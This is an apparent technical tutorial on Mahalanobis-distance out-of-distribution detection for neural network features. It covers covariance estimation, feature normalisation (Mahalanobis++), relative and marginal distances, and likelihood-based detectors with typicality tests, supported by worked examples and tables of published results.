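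x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the distance at x)

The method then runs the altered image through the network and uses the new distance as the score. For a small ε, the distance falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. It falls for both ID and OOD images, so the step helps only if it widens the gap between them. For example, if an ID image falls from 500 to 400 and an OOD image from 560 to 540, the gap grows from 60 to 140. Lee and colleagues don't prove that the gap must grow, and rely on their experiments. ODIN uses the same kind of step, but to increase the softmax probability of the predicted class.

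The second addition is to use several layers. The engineer repeats the fit at each chosen layer, with separate class means and a separate covariance, so that a new input has one distance d_ℓ per layer. The final score is a weighted sum:

OOD score(x) = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + ... + w_L d_L

Lee and colleagues took the features at the end of every block of layers in the network. They set the weight given to each layer by logistic regression, a standard method for finding the weighted sum that best separates two groups, here ID images and outliers. A layer that doesn't help to separate them should get a weight near zero. The weights depend on which outliers the engineer supplies.

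The additions increase the computation needed for each prediction. The basic detector runs the network once, but Lee and colleagues' algorithm takes a separate gradient step for every layer, so each layer adds a gradient computation and another run. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* applies the gradient step by default with ε = 0.002, so a user who wants the basic detector has to set ε to zero.

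### The results in 2018

Lee and colleagues measured what each addition contributed, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD dataset.

| Detector | OOD inputs detected when accepting 95% of ID inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, basic | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis with gradient step | 92.26% | 98.30% |
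| Mahalanobis with layer sum | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The basic detector beat the softmax baseline by 22 points but trailed ODIN by 32. Either addition alone improved it by about 37 points, and the two together by about 42, so they largely corrected the same errors. The detector's early reputation was based on the last row, where most of the improvement over the baseline came from the additions rather than the Gaussian fit.

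Lee and colleagues tuned both additions on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset that they were about to test. They used these images to choose ε from 11 values between 0 and 0.2 and to fit the layer weights. They also chose ODIN's settings using such images. Only the softmax baseline and the basic Mahalanobis detector had nothing to tune, so the fair comparison for a user without outliers is 32.47% for the baseline against 54.51% for basic Mahalanobis. This comparison covers only one pair of datasets, with 32-by-32-pixel images.

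### Replacing outliers with adversarial images

Because a user might have no OOD images, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which an engineer can make from ID data alone. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. These images cut the CIFAR-100 ResNet's accuracy from 78.34% to 11.67%.

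The next table compares the two ways of tuning the full detector. Each figure is the share of OOD inputs the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, averaged over the three OOD datasets Lee and colleagues used for that network.

| Network and training data | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.8% | 80.3% |
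| DenseNet, SVHN | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 89.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.2% | 56.3% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 99.4% | 97.7% |

Three of the six networks lost less than two points on average, while the CIFAR-100 ResNet lost 35. Some drops on single datasets were larger than these averages. Detection of SVHN inputs fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and from 91.9% to 41.9% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

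Lee and colleagues say that their detector's settings can be tuned on ID samples while maintaining performance, and that their detector tuned on adversarial images outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images. The second claim holds by detection rate for 15 of the 18 pairs in their results. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD dataset, and the gap is large on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where their detector reaches 41.9% and ODIN reaches 62.7%.

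A likely reason is that adversarial images differ from training images by small changes spread over all the pixels, while street numbers differ in what they depict. Layer weights that help detect the first kind of difference may not help detect the second. A user who tunes on adversarial images can't tell in advance whether the result will be closer to 99.1% or 41.9%. Müller and Hein describe the Mahalanobis distance as free of hyperparameters. This is true of the basic version, which therefore avoids the problem.

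### When the covariance has no inverse

The score requires the inverse of S, which exists only if the training features vary in every direction. A single ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every training image has zero variance and makes S singular, meaning that it has no inverse. S is also singular if there are too few training examples. Once the class means are subtracted, N examples from C classes can vary in at most N − C directions, so 1,024 features and ten classes require at least 1,034 examples, and many more for a reliable estimate.

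One standard workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and gives directions with no variance a weight of zero. This can ruin a detector. Suppose the few training inputs in the P and Q example all had the same value in the second feature, so the estimated covariance was diag(4, 0). Its pseudoinverse is diag(0.25, 0). P still scores 2.25, but Q now scores 0, the score for the most familiar input possible.

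Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much estimating the covariance from too few examples hurts detection on a chatbot task. The ID classes are the requests a chatbot can handle, and the OOD inputs are requests it cannot. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five examples for each of 12 classes. With the covariance also estimated from those 60 examples, the AUROC was 85.0% and FPR95 was 75.4%. With the same training but the covariance estimated from the full dataset of about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9% and FPR95 fell to 4.9%. The features were therefore good enough for detection, and the poor covariance estimate had caused the weaker results. Most of the gain came with the first 400 or so examples.

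A user with 60 examples can't borrow 30,000, but can correct the estimate by shrinkage, which mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_shrunk = (1 − α) S + α · v · I

Here v is the average variance of the d features, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage pulls every eigenvalue towards v, so none stays at zero. In the singular example above, v is 2, and α = 0.1 gives diag(3.8, 0.2). P then scores 2.4 and Q scores 20, which restores the right order.

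The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true covariance. A cruder option, the Van Ness estimator, sets all correlations to zero and keeps only the variances. Talur and colleagues tested all three corrections, fixing α at 0.1 for plain shrinkage. The table gives the AUROC with five training examples per class.

| Dataset | Examples used for the covariance | Uncorrected | Shrinkage | Energy score |
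|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 classes | 15 | 71.39% | 94.94% | 93.43% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.63% | 90.23% | 88.92% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.13% | 94.39% | 93.92% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34% | 94.84% | 94.95% |

Shrinkage helped most when there were the fewest examples. With ten examples per class on CLINC150, or 1,500 in all, it no longer made a difference (96.05% against 96.07%). Ledoit–Wolf came within a tenth of a point of the fixed α on all four datasets, so choosing α carefully mattered little here. Talur and colleagues report that the corrected distances beat the other detectors on three of the four datasets, but the lead over the energy score is at most 1.5 points, less than the variation between their 20 repetitions. With so few examples, shrinkage mainly brings the Mahalanobis detector level with the energy score, which needs no training data.

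Shrinkage can make scores worse when the original estimate is sound. With the true covariance diag(4, 0.25), α = 0.1 raises the smaller variance to about 0.44, and Q's score falls from 16 to about 9. In image features, much of the signal is in directions of small variance, so heavy shrinkage could hide the OOD inputs that the detector is best at finding. It is reasonable to check the scores on held-out data, and to use Ledoit–Wolf when examples are scarce compared with features. *MM++* (2026), a recent detector that fits Gaussians at several layers, applies Ledoit–Wolf at each layer for this reason.

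Many implementations only add a small constant to the diagonal. Adding λ times the identity keeps every eigenvalue at or above λ, so the inverse always exists (University of British Columbia lecture slides). PyTorch-OOD adds 0.000001. Its code also sums the products in step 3 without dividing by N, which makes every score smaller by a factor of N. This leaves the ranking of inputs almost unchanged, but it weakens the effect of the added constant. With 50,000 training images, it is equivalent to adding only 0.00000000002 to the covariance.

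That prevents a division by zero but leaves an extreme weight on any direction without variance. If a neuron's output was 0 for all 50,000 images and is 0.01 for a new one, that neuron alone adds about 5,000 times as much to the score as all 1,024 features of an ordinary image combined. The engineer should look for such neurons before fitting and remove them or apply real shrinkage.

Outliers in the training data cause the opposite error. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how training features far from the rest can stretch the covariance towards OOD inputs and make those inputs look close. If a few mislabelled images raised the second variance in the example from 0.25 to 1, Q's score would drop from 16 to 4.

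### Feature maps, storage and new classes

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. A layer with 64 maps of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 activations, and their covariance matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. Lee and colleagues replaced each map with its average, which reduces this layer to 64 features and the covariance matrix to 4,096 entries. The averages record how much of each pattern an image contains but not where, so an image with familiar parts in the wrong places may go undetected.

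The detector needs little memory at the penultimate layer. With 1,024 features, the covariance matrix has 1,048,576 entries, or about 4 megabytes at four bytes each. The means of 1,000 classes take up about the same amount. A separate covariance matrix for each class would need over 4 gigabytes in total, and each matrix would have to be estimated from the images of one class alone. These are practical reasons to share one matrix even if the classes differ in spread.

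According to Talur and colleagues, scoring an input takes one matrix-vector multiplication per class. An engineer can reduce this to one in total by finding a matrix W with WᵀW = S⁻¹ and multiplying all the class means by W in advance. At test time, the detector multiplies the new features by W and computes ordinary squared distances to the transformed means. In the example, W is diag(0.5, 2), which moves P to (1.5, 0) and Q to (0, 4). Their squared distances from the mean of A are then 2.25 and 16.

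Because the fit consists only of averages, the engineer can also add a class without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance, and then update the shared matrix for C existing classes:

S_new = [C/(C + 1)] · S + [1/(C + 1)] · S_{C+1}

They tested this by training a ResNet on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and adding the other half one at a time. They scored each method by the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones. The Mahalanobis classifier reached 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a retrained softmax layer and 32.9% for ordinary distance to the class means. The update gives each class equal weight, whereas the original fit weights classes by their number of images. A new class with few examples can therefore add a lot of noise to the shared matrix.

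## Checking the Gaussian assumption and repairing it

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance matrix. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions to find out why the detector works on some networks and fails on others. Their main example is a SwinV2-B network that its developers trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet-1K. It classifies 87.1% of ImageNet-1K images correctly. But with OOD inputs from NINCO, a set of photos from classes outside ImageNet-1K, the detector's FPR95 on this network is 58.2%. On ViT-B16-augreg, which has a lower accuracy of 84.5%, the FPR95 is 31.3%. ("Augreg" is the name of its training recipe, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation.)

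### Three checks on the training features

An engineer can test the assumptions with the training features and labels already used for the fit. The simplest check uses the norm (length) of each feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Gaussian features in high dimension should have nearly constant norms, because the squared norm adds up many squared terms whose random variations largely cancel. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm has an average of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45, so the norm is nearly always between 30 and 34. For a general Gaussian with mean μ_i and variance λ_i along each eigenvector of its covariance, the formulas are:

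average of the squared norm = sum of (λ_i + μ_i²)

variance of the squared norm = sum of (2λ_i² + 4λ_i μ_i²)

Feature norms vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance, so the engineer needs a baseline specific to the network. Müller and Hein sampled artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their norms with those of the real features. The artificial norms varied little within each class. The real norms of SwinV2-B had heavy tails, with far more extreme values than a Gaussian produces, and their averages differed strongly between classes.

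Kamoi and Kobayashi point to the softmax classifier as a likely cause. It multiplies the features by each class's weights, so the direction of a feature vector largely decides the class, and its length can vary. In a digit classifier that they restricted to two features, each class spread out along its own ray from the origin, and a single covariance matrix can't describe rays that point in different directions. With clothing images as the OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.78% on this network, compared with 82.88% for ordinary distance.

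A quantile plot checks whether the features are Gaussian along one direction at a time. The engineer subtracts the class mean from every training feature vector, measures the result along the chosen direction, divides by the standard deviation and sorts the values. The plot compares each value with the one a Gaussian would have at the same rank, so Gaussian data give a straight diagonal line. If the tail is heavy, for example if 0.1% of the values exceed 6 rather than the Gaussian 3.1, the line bends away from the diagonal at the end. Müller and Hein plotted three directions for each network and found heavy tails in SwinV2-B and in DeiT3, another image network, while the augreg network stayed close to the diagonal.

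To test the shared covariance, they measured how far each class's own covariance S_c departs from the shared matrix S:

A = S^(−1/2) (S_c − S) S^(−1/2)

deviation = [2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²] / [d(d + 2)]

Here d is the number of features and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first line rescales the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. The second line gives the squared relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions. In the earlier example with a shared covariance of diag(4, 0.25), a class with covariance diag(6, 0.25) has A = diag(0.5, 0) and a deviation of 0.094. If a class's variance differs from the shared variance by the same fraction in every direction, the deviation is the square of that fraction. Averaged over classes, the deviation is 0.26 for SwinV2-B, equivalent to a 51% difference in every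 direction, and 0.05 for the augreg network, equivalent to 22%.

### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

On SwinV2-B, inputs with longer feature vectors get higher OOD scores, whether they are ID or OOD. Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the OOD images, taken from NINCO, by a factor α and left the ID features unchanged. At α = 2, the detector flagged every OOD image. At about α = 0.5, it accepted all of them as ID, and it still did so at α = 0, where their feature vectors are all zeros.

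The number of features explains why a distance-based detector accepts a vector of zeros. With 1,024 features, an ordinary ID input has a squared distance of about 1,024 from its class mean, so the threshold has to be higher than that. Since the detector rejects only large distances, an input can lie much closer to a class mean than any real image does and still pass.

Suppose that the threshold is 1,100, an OOD input has a distance of 1,200 from the nearest class mean, and the origin has a distance of 300 from that mean. If the input's deviation from the mean is unrelated to the mean itself, multiplying its features by α changes the distance to

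α² · 1,200 + (1 − α)² · 300

This is 5,100 at α = 2, but only 375 at α = 0.5 and 300 at α = 0. Shortening the vector shrinks all the small deviations that made the input look unusual.

Black or single-colour images tend to produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors, which explains why the detector can miss them. But Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photos, such as those in NINCO, often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet photos, so an engineer can't rely on a short norm alone to identify OOD inputs.

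### Scaling every feature vector to length one

Müller and Hein's repair, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm:

f_scaled = f / ‖f‖

Dividing a feature vector by its length scales it to length 1, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The engineer scales the training features this way, computes the class means and shared covariance from the scaled vectors, and scales each new input's features before computing its distance. Multiplying an input's features by a positive number then doesn't change its score.

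The repair needs no additional access, but it needs the individual training features. An engineer who kept only the old class means and covariance can't calculate the new ones from them, because each training vector has a different norm.

On the networks with heavy tails, scaling the feature vectors to length one moved the quantile plots closer to the diagonal and made the class variances more alike. The scaled vectors still can't be exactly Gaussian, because they lie on a sphere. The table compares the variance deviation and the FPR95 on NINCO before and after scaling for six networks, all trained on other data in addition to ImageNet-1K.

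| Network | Deviation before | Deviation after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| ViT-B16-CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

The deviation doesn't predict how well the detector works. ConvNeXtV2-B has nearly the same deviation as SwinV2-B but about half its FPR95, and augreg2 has a moderate deviation but the worst FPR95 of the six. The check can show that an assumption fails, but the engineer still has to test the detector itself.

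Scaling also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. When the detector accepted 95% of ID images, the images it rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. With 50 test images per class, as in ImageNet's validation set, random rejection would affect about 920 classes, so even after scaling, the shared covariance fits some classes better than others.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also scales features to length one, then adds 0.00001 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix so that it can be inverted. The variances of unit-length vectors sum to at most 1, so with 1,024 features they average less than 0.001. The constant is then at least 1% of the average variance and may exceed the smallest variances. A constant that was negligible for the raw features could therefore hide OOD inputs that differ in directions of small variance.

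### The 44-network comparison

Müller and Hein tested the repair on 44 public ImageNet networks, using two near-OOD datasets (NINCO and SSB-hard) and three far-OOD datasets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O). Scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and raised the average AUROC from 89.1% to 91.2%. ViM, a subspace detector and the best alternative not based on the Mahalanobis distance, averaged an FPR95 of 41.9%.

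The gain differs greatly between networks. The largest was on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, where the average FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the average gain would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6. The lowest FPR95 was 17.7%, on a large EVA02 network, so the detector still accepted more than one in six OOD images.

Scaling also helped with noise tests, in which the OOD inputs are simple synthetic images. A detector fails one of the 17 tests if it accepts at least 10% of the images as in-distribution. SwinV2-B went from 10 failures to none. Of the 39 networks for which Müller and Hein list results, 19 passed every test with scaling, up from 4. But scaling barely changed the results for two networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. A ConvNeXt-B went from 16 failures to 15, and a DeiT3-B16 went from 14 to 15. Large variations in norm are therefore only part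 of the reason the detector misses these images.

On three of the 44 networks, scaling made the average FPR95 worse:

| Network | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16-augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The two augreg networks already met the assumptions fairly well. Their norms varied little and did not correlate with the OOD score, so scaling had nothing to correct. It may also have removed some useful information about length, which would explain why the results got slightly worse. The ResNet-50's FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD ones.

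Whether a network's feature norms are regular depends on the details of training. The augreg2 network in the earlier table has the same architecture and ImageNet-21k training as ViT-B16-augreg, but its final training on ImageNet-1K used a different learning rate and different augmentations. Its accuracy is slightly higher, at 85.1%, but its norms vary widely, and scaling lowered its average FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%. An engineer therefore can't rely on the architecture or the accuracy to decide whether to scale. If there is no OOD data to test on, scaling is the safer default, since it raised the average FPR95 by at most 2.9 points on any of the 44 networks and often lowered it by more than 10.

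Janiak and colleagues propose a version with an adjustable amount of normalisation, β, which changes the lengths of feature vectors but not their directions. They choose β from ID data alone. In most of their settings this worked better than any fixed normalisation, and it sometimes did nearly as well as choosing β with the help of OOD samples. They also found two properties of the ID features that track how well the detector works on a network: the number of directions in which features vary locally, and how quickly the variances within a class fall off from the largest to the smallest.

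### Subtracting the distance to one overall Gaussian

An earlier repair changes the score and leaves the features alone. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit an additional Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels. If μ_0 and S_0 are its mean and covariance, the relative Mahalanobis distance is:

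OOD score(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c) − (f − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (f − μ_0)

The difference corresponds to a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the nearest class fits the features than a general model of the training data does.

In the earlier example, class A has its mean at (0, 0), class B at (6, 0), and both have covariance diag(4, 0.25). With equal class sizes, the overall mean is (3, 0). The overall variance of the first feature is 4 within the classes plus 9 between their means, so S_0 is diag(13, 0.25).

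| Point | Distance to the nearest class | Distance to the overall Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Q = (0, 2) | 16 | 9/13 + 16 = 16.69 | −0.69 |
| Mean of class A = (0, 0) | 0 | 9/13 = 0.69 | −0.69 |

The ranking of P and Q reverses. Q's unusual second feature adds 16 to both distances, so it cancels in the subtraction and Q gets the same score as the centre of class A. The subtraction discards everything that doesn't help tell the classes apart.

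The same cancellation occurs with more features. S_0 equals S plus the spread of the class means, and the means of C classes differ in at most C − 1 directions. The relative distance therefore depends on the features only through the differences between the logits of the linear discriminant model. On CIFAR-10, this reduces 512 features to nine numbers. On ImageNet-1K, with 1,024 features, up to 999 numbers remain, so the subtraction discards much less.

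Discarding directions can help detect near-OOD inputs. If the features are Gaussian, the distance for ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of 32 when computed over 512 directions, but only about 4 when computed over nine. An unfamiliar class that adds 20 to the distance in those nine directions is therefore easier to detect from them alone than from all 512.

Ren and colleagues report improvements on images, chatbot requests and DNA sequences, with AUROC gains of up to 15% on DNA. Müller and Hein's FPR95 averages over 44 networks show where the subtraction helps and how much of the gain remains after scaling the features to length one.

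| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29.1% | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 52.9% | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 53.3% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

On raw features, the subtraction gains 3.7 points on near-OOD images and loses 1.4 on far-OOD ones. On scaled features, the near-OOD gain disappears and the far-OOD loss grows to 6.3 points, so for ImageNet networks there is little reason to subtract as well as scale. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* instead adjusts the covariance, and reports that this improves near-OOD detection on a ResNet-18 with both the plain and the relative distance.

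### One Gaussian without class labels

The term that Ren and colleagues subtract is a detector in its own right. Kamoi and Kobayashi call it the marginal Mahalanobis distance and use it as the OOD score:

OOD score(x) = (f − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (f − μ_0)

It needs hidden activations and training inputs, but no labels. The original Mahalanobis score is by definition the sum of the marginal and relative distances, which for Q is 16.69 − 0.69 = 16.

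Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the main tests of Lee and colleagues on 18 combinations of a network and an OOD dataset. They compared the original and marginal versions, both using several layers and the gradient step, with settings tuned on OOD samples. When accepting 95% of ID inputs, the original detected an average of 94.6% of OOD inputs and the marginal version 94.3%. The original did better in eight cases, the marginal version in seven, and they tied in three. No gap exceeded 3.2 percentage points.

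The results were more mixed when Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the detectors on adversarial images. On a DenseNet trained on SVHN, the marginal version detected 82.9% of CIFAR-10 images, while the original detected 95.8%. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the marginal version detected 46.7% of scenes from the LSUN dataset, while the original detected 26.7%. Class labels also mattered more for detecting some adversarial attacks. For one attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC was 85.3% with class means and 73.5% without them.

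Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute the distance's success to the directions of small variance, which matter little for classification. Lee and colleagues had described the distance as a measure of confidence in the classification, but if that were the main reason it works, removing the classes should have ruined it. Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation also fits the finding that the relative distance does worse on far-OOD inputs, since it discards directions that don't separate the classes.

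The evidence comes mostly from OOD images that look quite different from the training images, such as street numbers and scenes. The marginal distance also cannot detect an OOD input that lies at the overall mean. P lies there, halfway between the two classes, so its marginal distance is 0, the score of the most familiar input possible.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also found a different explanation for the gradient step, which alters each image to reduce its distance before scoring. The step improved detection because it overshot the minimum distance. With small steps, the distance fell more for OOD images than for ID images, which should make detection worse. With larger steps, the distance passed its minimum and rose again, much faster for OOD images. At a step size of 0.01, the average distance was far above its original value for SVHN images but still below it for CIFAR-10 images.

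### Separate covariances and estimation error

Because class variances differ, another possible repair is to give each class its own covariance matrix. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated what happens when there are too few examples to estimate that matrix. They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian, fitted a Gaussian to the training points and compared the Mahalanobis distances of the two sets.

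With 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, the training points have an average squared distance of 2,000. New points from the same distribution lie much farther away, because the fit follows accidental patterns in the training points. For n training points and d features, the expected squared distance of a new point is about d · n/(n − d), or 3,333 here. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that an OOD input stands out only if its squared distance is above about 3,800, and that 20,000 training points would lower this to 2,500. With 5,000 training points, a threshold based on training scores would reject nearly all new ID inputs, so the engineer has to set it on held-out inputs.

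The simulation has the same dimensions as a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 features and 5,000 images per class. On that network, Maciejewski and colleagues measured the gap between training and test distances with Welch's t statistic, which is larger when two averages differ more clearly. The statistic was 40.1 with separate covariances and 8.8 with a shared one, which is about the same as for ordinary distance. Sharing a covariance therefore gives a much more stable estimate, though it fits individual classes poorly.

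Another possible repair for heavy tails is an estimator that gives less weight to outliers. Maciejewski and colleagues tried one, the Minimum Covariance Determinant, and found that it widened the gap between training and test distances in high dimensions.

They also ran a simulation in which the shared-covariance detector fell to an AUROC of about 50%. The simulation used 2,000 features and only 1,000 training points in each of two classes, too few for the covariance matrix to have the inverse that the detector needs. With 10,000 points per class, the detector nearly matched a neighbour-based method.

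Maciejewski and colleagues compared four distances on real images, using a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. "Variances only" means that each class has its own variances and all correlations are set to zero. The results are AUROC values.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Ordinary distance | Variances only | Shared covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
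| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 98.8% | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

No variant was best on every pair of datasets. On both near-OOD pairs, where each CIFAR dataset served as OOD data for the other, ordinary distance did best and the shared covariance did worst. These results come from only two networks and unscaled features, so they can't establish a general ranking. But they are a reason to include ordinary distance in any comparison, since it needs no extra data and could do best.

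### Training the network to produce Gaussian features

The remaining repairs change the network so that its features suit the detector. Deep-MCDD (2020) replaces the final linear layer with distances to learned class centres, and trains the network so that each class's features form a spherical Gaussian with its own spread. During training, MAPLE (2023) splits classes whose features are not Gaussian into clusters that are closer to Gaussian, and trains the network to treat each cluster as a class. Both methods need access to the weights, gradients, training inputs and labels, as well as control over training.

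Contrastive training also requires this access, although some versions work without labels. It pulls the features of related images together and pushes those of other images apart. The usual loss compares only the directions of feature vectors, so training leaves their lengths largely unconstrained. This explains why scaling the features helped the contrastive ResNet-50 so much, raising its AUROC on NINCO from 48.2%, slightly below chance, to 88.1%.

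SSD+, a method from 2021, combines contrastive training with a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features. Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of about 66% on NINCO for SSD+ with a ResNet-50 that had 700 epochs (passes through the training data) of contrastive training. A large ConvNeXtV2 network with Mahalanobis++ reached 18.4% without retraining. This shows that a user may gain more from choosing a stronger pretrained network, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of contrastive training because the two networks differ in size and training data. In a closer comparison of two ResNet-50s, both with Mahalanobis++, the contrastively trained one had an FPR95 of 59.6% and the ordinary one 61.0%.

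The Mahalanobis detector can perform poorly when training arranges features by distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested Matching Networks, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of labelled examples. On a network trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets, with a different set of characters as the OOD data, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 57.5%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary distance. On an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC, 80.7% compared with 47.5% for ordinary distance.

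Making each class's features more compact doesn't reliably improve OOD detection either. CenterLoss adds a training penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class centre, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that this hurts OOD detection. An engineer who can retrain the network therefore still has to compare the retrained network's OOD detection with that of Mahalanobis++ on the original network.

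## Fitting mixtures, flows and diffusion models to features

A Mahalanobis detector describes the features of every class with an ellipse of the same shape. Normalizing flows and diffusion models are neural networks that can learn densities of almost any shape, including curved or heavy-tailed ones. Researchers first fitted these models to raw images, but the resulting OOD detectors were unreliable. Fitting them to features instead removes some causes of that failure.

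### The failure on raw images

A generative model of images learns a probability density p over all the pixel values of an image, so −log p could serve directly as an OOD score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

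| Glow trained on | ID test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than new images from their own training distribution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector based on −log p would rank street numbers as more familiar than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

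The likelihoods of the whole SVHN test set were shifted upwards, not just those of a few odd images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, and stopping training early did not prevent it. The pattern is one-sided, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

Their partial explanation is that SVHN pixels have averages close to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less, so SVHN images lie near the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where a smooth density tends to be high.

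### Density and the typical set

An input can have a high density under a Gaussian and still be very unusual. The earlier check on feature norms used 1,024 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and nearly all samples from that distribution lie about 32 from the mean. But the density at distance r from the mean is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the mean and lower by a factor of exp(512) at a distance of 32.

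Samples almost never fall near the mean because the region around it has so little volume. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and the volume of a thin shell at distance r from the mean grows as r to the power 1,023. Density multiplied by shell volume is greatest at r ≈ 32. The typical set, which is the region that contains nearly all the samples, is therefore a thin shell around that radius and excludes the mean, where the density is highest.

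Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that this explains the failure on images. They point out that a FashionMNIST model gave its highest density to an all-black image but never generated one. Their typicality test therefore rejects inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low:

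1. Compute −log p for every training input and take the average, H.
2. Compute the average of −log p over a batch of M new inputs.
3. Reject the batch if this average differs from H by more than a threshold ε.

The threshold ε is the 99th percentile of the distance between H and a batch's average, estimated from repeated draws of M held-out ID inputs. The table gives the share of OOD batches the test rejected with Glow. The test rejected at most 2% of ID batches in these experiments.

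| Glow trained on | OOD dataset | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

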